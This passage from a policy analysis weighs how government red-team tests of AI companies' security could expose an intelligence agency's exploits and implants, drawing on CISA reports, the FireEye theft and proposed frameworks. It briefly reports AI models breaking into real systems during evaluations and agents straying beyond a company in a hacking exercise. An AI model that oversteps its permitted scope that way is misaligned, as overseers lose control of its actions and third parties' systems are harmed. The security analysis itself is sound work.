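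### Courts, Congress, investors and insurers

A lawsuit might prevent a company from deleting the records, even if it had agreed to. American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect to be sued, and judges can order them to keep more. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to save chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied until that September. A similar order after a data breach could cover logs that happened to include a government test.

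Hiring a lawyer to supervise the investigation doesn't always keep the findings private. In 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One give an investigator's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed the report for business reasons anyway. The government has a stronger defence, because it can claim that evidence is a state secret and ask the judge to exclude it. But making that claim in public would suggest that there was a secret to protect.

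Members of Congress can also ask a company for records of a test. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, the Office of Representative Casar pressed it for the instructions given to the models and the records of their reasoning. A letter from one congressman has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress could just as naturally ask what happened in a test if the testers were human.

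Investors are entitled to some of this information. Listed companies in the United States must report a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The rule covers *unauthorised* events, so an agreed test should not trigger it. It is less clear what a company would have to tell investors about the test's result. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, partly because it had described the risk of intrusions as hypothetical when it knew of real ones. If an AI company told investors that its weights "could" be stolen after a government team had shown how, it would face questions about whether that warning was enough. These rules could apply to Anthropic if it lists its shares. It disclosed in June that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI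 Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

Insurers ask about security before they sell a cyber policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy because of wrong answers about its login checks, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A company that failed a government test might therefore have to disclose the weakness to its insurer.

Investors and insurers need to know that a weakness exists, but they don't need the exploit, so a carefully written report could leave it out. But a plaintiff in a lawsuit may want the original files to check what the report left out.

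### What CISA's red teams used and who noticed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) regularly attacks organisations' networks at their request and publishes some of the results without naming the organisations. Three of its reports are the best public evidence of what happens when a government team runs such a test.

In 2022 CISA's team broke into a large operator of critical infrastructure and moved between several of its sites. The organisation had mature security but detected nothing, even when the team tried to trigger a response.

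The second test, against a federal agency in early 2023, imitated a state's hackers. The team got in through a known flaw in an unpatched web server and told its contacts at the agency. The agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and never searched the server thoroughly. In the meantime, somebody added an exploit for the flaw to a popular hacking toolkit, and CISA learned that an unknown outsider had also used the flaw. A real attack can therefore overlap with a test, and defenders who know about the test may attribute every trace to the testers.

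The third report, from November 2024, describes how CISA's team entered another critical infrastructure organisation through a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a web server. A private company had installed it during an earlier security assessment and hadn't removed it. The organisation's endpoint software caught only a few of CISA's tools, and when it blocked one, nobody read the alert.

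So defenders often miss a government team, and a test may well end without anyone capturing its tools. That is only mildly reassuring for an agency with real secrets, because most of the records in the table above exist whether or not anyone looks at them during the test. The company will study them once it learns what happened, since the purpose of the test is to find out why it missed the attack.

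CISA can publish so much because its teams relied on known flaws, deceptive emails and badly configured systems. The reports describe no zero-days. The NSA has made a similar choice with small defence contractors, offering to test their networks for free with automated attacks run by a commercial product from Horizon3.ai. The June memorandum's promise of support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners" might mean only this kind of testing.

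### How financial regulators handle the results

Banks have more experience of such tests than AI companies do. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo a realistic attack on their live systems at least every three years.

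The regulator leaves the attack to others, usually a private company, which uses intelligence about hackers who might target the bank. A small group inside the bank supervises, and the bank's defenders don't know about the test. Afterwards the regulator gets a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems. Under the EU law, the bank's contract with outside testers must cover how they store, report and destroy the results. The Bank of England publishes common weaknesses from many tests without naming the banks that had them.

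An AI company could borrow most of this, but the ownership of the tools would be different. A bank's testers bring software that they use on many clients and expect some clients to detect, so the rules mainly protect the bank's secrets. In a test with an intelligence agency's toolkit, both sides would have secrets to protect, and the company's right to study the attack would conflict with the agency's wish to get its tools back.

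### The theft of FireEye's testing tools

On 8 December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that state hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. An employee had noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to receive login codes for a colleague's account. FireEye's investigation uncovered a much larger operation, in which the hackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds, a widely used program for managing networks. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

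FireEye didn't know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them, so it released more than 300 detection rules that anyone could add to their security software. It also listed 16 known flaws that the tools exploited, so that people could check whether they had installed the patches. It told investors the same day. FireEye said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the stolen tools.

This was close to the ideal response, whereas the CIA had no such measures ready after Vault 7. But FireEye's problem was easier because none of its tools contained a zero-day and some were already public, so it gave up little by telling others how to recognise them. An intelligence agency that lost a zero-day during a test would have to give up the exploit to protect anyone else.

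## Which exposure routes a test against an AI company would open

An intelligence agency that used its own toolkit in a government test would have much more to lose than FireEye did. The argument that the test would put the toolkit at risk goes like this:

1. A convincing test needs tools like those a top state would use.
2. Using such tools puts them on systems that the agency doesn't control.
3. Those systems record what happens on them and share some of the records with other companies.
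4. So the test opens exposure routes that stay closed while the tools sit in the agency's archive.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes almost exactly this kind of test. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, would use zero-day exploits in quarterly "live-fire" exercises against important AI systems. Security Level 5 is the top of RAND's scale, where a company could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare such an operation to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They thank senior security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing to their draft, so people at both companies are at least thinking about such attackers.

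### Does a convincing test need a state's own tools?

Most hackers don't need secret exploits. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) explains that professional testers look for easy weaknesses with well-known tools before trying anything harder, because real attackers do the same. If a company fails at that stage, the testers don't have to risk exposing a secret tool.

A company that passes the test may still be unable to stop a top state. RAND (2024), in its study of how to protect model weights, argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a very different problem from one with two. Monitoring software and an extra layer of defence may stop someone with a few exploits, but an attacker with many can get past both. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that no commercial service can fully imitate such an attacker. Three of them work for Irregular, which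 sells security tests, and this makes the admission more believable.

A harder objection is that the testers can pretend to have the exploits. The company could give them control of an engineer's laptop and see how far they get. Gekker and colleagues suggest simulating zero-days in a similar way, and giving the testers employees' passwords and detailed knowledge of the systems. RAND recommends testing each layer of defence separately, as if the others had already failed.

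Some defences are easy to judge this way. RAND gives the example of a server that lets researchers run code on the weights but sends back at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying one terabyte of weights at that rate would take about 285 years, whatever exploit the thief had used on a researcher's laptop. The testers mainly need to check that nobody can lift the limit.

A test that used a real zero-day might also prove only what the company already accepts, since Anthropic, for example, doesn't claim it can stop such an attack.

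But if the company hands over the laptop so that testers can pretend to have broken into it, the test won't show whether staff would have noticed a real break-in. The testers also start only from places that somebody thought of, and because they test layers separately, they can miss a single flaw that opens several at once. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about what would stop a top state. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones. An attack with unfamiliar tools would provide some evidence on that question.

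A test of whether defenders would notice a top state's hackers needs secret tools, but they don't have to be the agency's best ones. The agency could write an implant just for the test that shares no code or servers with its real ones. It could also buy an exploit, since RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million.

### Would the tools leave the agency's control?

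The agency could keep its tools to itself by building a copy of the company's systems in its own facility and attacking the copy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends something similar for part of its proposal, in which US intelligence teams would break into AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms would separately try to corrupt the companies' models. The proposal is mainly aimed at tampering, not theft, but the break-ins would look much the same.

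For attacks on the models, they recommend isolated test systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars. They say they aren't sure the isolated systems would be realistic enough.

That doubt is stronger for theft, because attacking a replica shows whether the company's design is sound but not whether the company follows it. RAND lists badly configured systems and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to reach the weights. A replica built from the company's own plans would leave out any copy the company had forgotten. It would also have no busy staff who might ignore an alert, as staff did in one of CISA's tests.

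The agency could instead attack the real network with an implant that runs only in memory. Duqu 2.0 ran this way inside Kaspersky's network, but Kaspersky still recovered most of the toolkit. The company has a chance to copy any code that runs on its machines.

### Would the company keep the evidence and share it?

The best-protected part of an AI company might send no data outside the company. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights sit on a network with no outside connections, inside enclaves that run only tested and digitally signed code. Neither a copy of an implant there nor a report about it could reach an antivirus vendor's servers.

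That design is a goal for 2028 or 2029, and RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 wasn't yet achievable. Even if a company had built such a network, outside attackers would probably start with a less protected machine, such as an office laptop whose security software does report to a vendor.

Isolation also keeps records inside the company, but people and systems there still create them. At RAND's level 4, a company uses hardware to stop anyone from editing its logs, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network. It runs some monitoring systems that most employees can't see, and it repeatedly checks its devices for intruders, perhaps with help from outside firms. As a company's security improves, fewer records may reach vendors, but the agency will find it harder to get the rest erased. The executives who agreed to the test may not know where all of those records are.

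### How open each route would be

Spread is the easiest route to close, since testers with permission don't need a worm like Stuxnet. In one of RAND's level 4 checks, however, the company tests whether its network is isolated by placing software next to the weights that tries to copy itself and contact the internet. This software should contain no exploits or secret code, so that an escape would expose nothing important. An AI agent used to carry out the attack could also stray beyond the company without copying itself, as models did in the British institute's hacking exercise.

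By default, the company's security software could send the testers' tools to its vendor as telemetry. Nghia Hoang Pho's antivirus uploaded a whole archive of NSA files even though no one suspected an intrusion. The company could turn off this sharing before the test, but that might leave it less protected against real attackers, and its defenders might notice the change. It could limit the change to a few machines only if it knew where the testers would go.

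A test against an AI company would be most open to exposure through forensics. Some people at the company would expect the attack and want to learn from it, whereas an ordinary victim, such as Belgacom, has to suspect an intrusion before it investigates.

AI companies are unusually well equipped to find the flaw behind an exploit. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that AI agents can now find previously unknown vulnerabilities by themselves. An analyst with only part of an exploit, or a report of the crash it caused, could ask a model to look for the flaw.

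What they learn may also spread within the company. *Lockbox* (2026) describes a system in which AI reads reports of simulated attacks, picks out the attackers' techniques and identifies those the defenders' existing rules would miss. The defenders then write new rules. If a company did this after a government test, it could block methods the agency still uses elsewhere.

A contract could forbid the company from analysing the tools, and the company might want to stay on good terms with the NSA. Defense One (2026) reported that the agency's director decides which new models are advanced enough to fall under the government's voluntary testing before release. VandeHei compared the NSA's dealings with AI companies to a secret regulatory regime. But the employees who would investigate an alert wouldn't know about the test, so they couldn't follow its rules.

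The risk of rival capture depends on who else is inside the company's network or watching its traffic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing closed model weights as of December 2025, but it noted other breaches at leading AI companies. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the networks are free of intruders, since a foreign intelligence service that had got in would try to stay hidden. The companies with the weakest security most need a test, but they are also the most likely to have a foreign service already in their networks.

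A test team could check for intruders before bringing in anything secret, as the NSA's operators did with the Territorial Dispute scripts. The check would lower the risk, but it would miss an intelligence service whose tools nobody had identified, or one that was recording traffic outside the company.

Every copy, person and report that the test adds makes theft more likely. A skilled thief may need only the idea behind an exploit, not the code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that people can pass on some AI companies' technical secrets in a brief conversation or learn them from a glimpse of a screen. The same could be true of a software flaw. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of their tests but share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. Those lessons would help the other companies, but someone would have to remove every detail that pointed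 to a secret tool.

A test would also put the company at risk. RAND recommends giving testers the company's designs and source code, and the testers' report may amount to directions for reaching the weights. The agency would have to protect that report. After Joshua Schulte's theft from the CIA, a company would have good reason to ask where the agency would keep the report and who could read it.

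### Three ways to run the test

How far these routes open depends on the tools and on who knows about the test:

| | Secret zero-day, defenders not told | Announced test, cleared staff hold the logs | Publicly known tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence about | Whether anyone notices an unfamiliar attack | Which steps work and which leave traces | Basic weaknesses |
| Spread | Low if nothing copies itself | Low if nothing copies itself | Low if nothing copies itself |
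| Telemetry | Wide open | Narrow, if the company prepares the machines | Open, but vendors probably know the tools |
| Forensics | Wide open | Open to a few people | Open, with few secrets to find |
| Rival capture | Depends on who is inside | Depends on who is inside | A rival could learn methods, but no secret exploit |
| Theft | More copies, people and reports | More copies, but fewer people | Mainly the report |

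These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

The unannounced test with a live zero-day is closest to what Nevo proposes, and is the only one of the three that shows how defenders react without warning to an attack they have never seen. If the defenders miss the attack, the company learns that a state could probably evade them too. Catching it shows only that they can catch that team with those tools, and the agency may have lost an exploit.

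An unannounced test also exposes the tools to defenders who don't know they should keep them secret. An executive who knows about the test could step in before the defenders share the implant with outsiders, but this would reveal the test and end its value as a surprise.

In an announced test, the attackers and defenders can work side by side. Security people call this *purple-teaming*, because it combines a "red team" of attackers with a "blue team" of defenders. The attackers try a step, both sides check which systems recorded it, and the defenders can fix a gap and have the attackers try again. Gekker and colleagues expect this to produce richer findings than either team could alone. But such a test would reveal little about whether a tired analyst would have noticed the same alert in the middle of the night.

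Keeping all the logs with cleared staff would be difficult on a live network, because cloud providers and software suppliers hold some of the logs. It would be easier on a separate part of the network with its own monitoring. The government could also station its own people at the company. As a possible model for continuous testing, Gekker and colleagues point to the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site. Limiting access to fewer people would still leave some risk of theft, as Schulte and Peter Williams showed.

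Testing with publicly known tools has a precedent in Eligible Receiver, a classified US exercise in 1997. An NSA team used only public tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne write that the exercise showed that defences were inadequate and led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. Networks in 1997 had much weaker defences than a leading AI company has now, so the same approach might find fewer weaknesses there.

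Such a test is more useful if the company fails. If a team with public tools can break in, so can a top state, and the testers learn this without exposing any secret exploits. If the company passes, attackers with better tools might still get in. The testers can partly check this by starting again with access that the company gives them, as if they had already used a zero-day.

An agency would therefore do best to begin with known tools and granted access. It would need secret tools only if the company passed, mainly to test whether the defenders would notice an unfamiliar exploit or implant. Many companies might never reach that stage. Given the reported gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, a test without secret tools would probably find plenty to fix.

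### Would one more use matter?

According to RAND, once an agency has paid to find a flaw in widely used software, using it again may cost very little, but each use risks losing a flaw that could have served many other operations. That risk remains even if the agency's tools are already on many foreign computers, though the agency might argue that one more use adds little to it.

The reply leaves out how much risk a test can add, which an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agency has used an exploit against 50 targets, each with a 1% chance of capturing it. The chance that none of them did is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. If the agency then uses the exploit in a test with a 30% chance of capture, the chance that it is still secret falls to 0.605 × 0.7, or about 42%. Using the exploit against about 35 more ordinary targets would lower the chance by the same amount.

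The result depends mostly on the gap between the assumed chances of capture, 1% for an ordinary target and 30% for the test. Nobody outside the agencies knows the true figures, but the gap is probably large because most targets never learn they were attacked, whereas the AI company will find out and will have both the records and a reason to examine them. If careful planning cut the chance of capture in the test to 5%, the test would carry only about as much risk as five ordinary targets.

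The exploit could also remain useful after the company captures it. If the company shared only one in three captures with anyone else, the 30% risk would become a 10% risk of real loss, equal to about ten targets. This assumes the company wouldn't report the flaw or protect its own customers against it.

The agency also has less to lose with a heavily used exploit. If each target carries a 1% chance of exposure, an exploit used on 300 targets has only about a 5% chance of still being secret, and the test would cut that to about 3%. The reply is therefore reasonable for an old tool, but it is weakest for a new one that the agency has hardly used, which is also the kind most likely to surprise the defenders.

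On a quarterly schedule like Nevo's, four tests with the same exploit would reduce the original 60.5% to about 15%. The agency would soon need new exploits, and more of them if it tested several companies.

All of these figures treat each chance of capture as independent, but many targets use the same security vendors. A vendor that captures the exploit from one customer can then detect it on all its other customers' machines.

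### Is exposure to a friendly company a benefit?

Some people would welcome the exposure of an exploit, because it could lead to a patch that protects everyone who uses the software. The company might be well placed to make that happen. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* credits Anthropic with finding 10,000 flaws for defenders. It also relays a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the company's Mythos model for operations, possibly including attacks on networks in China and Iran. If that report is right, Anthropic is already close to the NSA and may know some of its secrets.

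In April, a person familiar with several intelligence agencies' thinking told Defense One (2026) that the agencies wanted secure code but also wanted to use AI to find network vulnerabilities. These aims can conflict, because a patch that makes code more secure can also remove a vulnerability the agencies would want to use.

A successful test would make that conflict hard to avoid. Suppose the testers reach the weights through an unknown flaw in a popular web browser. The agency then knows that any foreign service with the same exploit could reach them too. It can tell the browser's maker and lose the exploit against every target that installs the patch, or say nothing and leave the weights exposed. It could ask the company to turn off the faulty feature, but anyone told which feature to turn off would also know where to look for the flaw.

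Nevo would require companies to fix critical findings rapidly, and Gekker and colleagues suggest two weeks as a possible deadline for urgent ones. An AI company can't repair another firm's browser, so a full fix would normally mean telling the browser's maker about the flaw. In a programme like this, the government would therefore expect to lose the zero-day after using it to find the weakness, even if nobody captured it.

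The public would gain most if another country's hackers were already using the exploit, as Buckeye did with its version of an NSA exploit. But an agency that thinks a flaw is too dangerous to keep can report it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process without testing anyone. The test would add evidence of how dangerous the flaw is, which could change the review board's decision.

The argument doesn't work for implants, which have no single flaw that a software maker can patch. The AI company also gains little lasting protection from learning to recognise an implant that foreign services don't use. The agency could lose a great deal, because analysts can link one captured implant to others in unrelated operations and expose them. That is a strong reason to write a separate implant for the test.

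For exploits, the agency could reduce the conflict by using flaws it has already decided to disclose. A software maker usually needs some time to prepare a patch. Until the patch comes out, the exploit is unfamiliar to almost all defenders, so the agency could test a company with it and lose little that it wasn't about to lose anyway. But the agency couldn't choose the flaw freely. The flaw might not affect any software the company uses, and the board may have chosen to disclose it because it was less useful than the ones kept secret.
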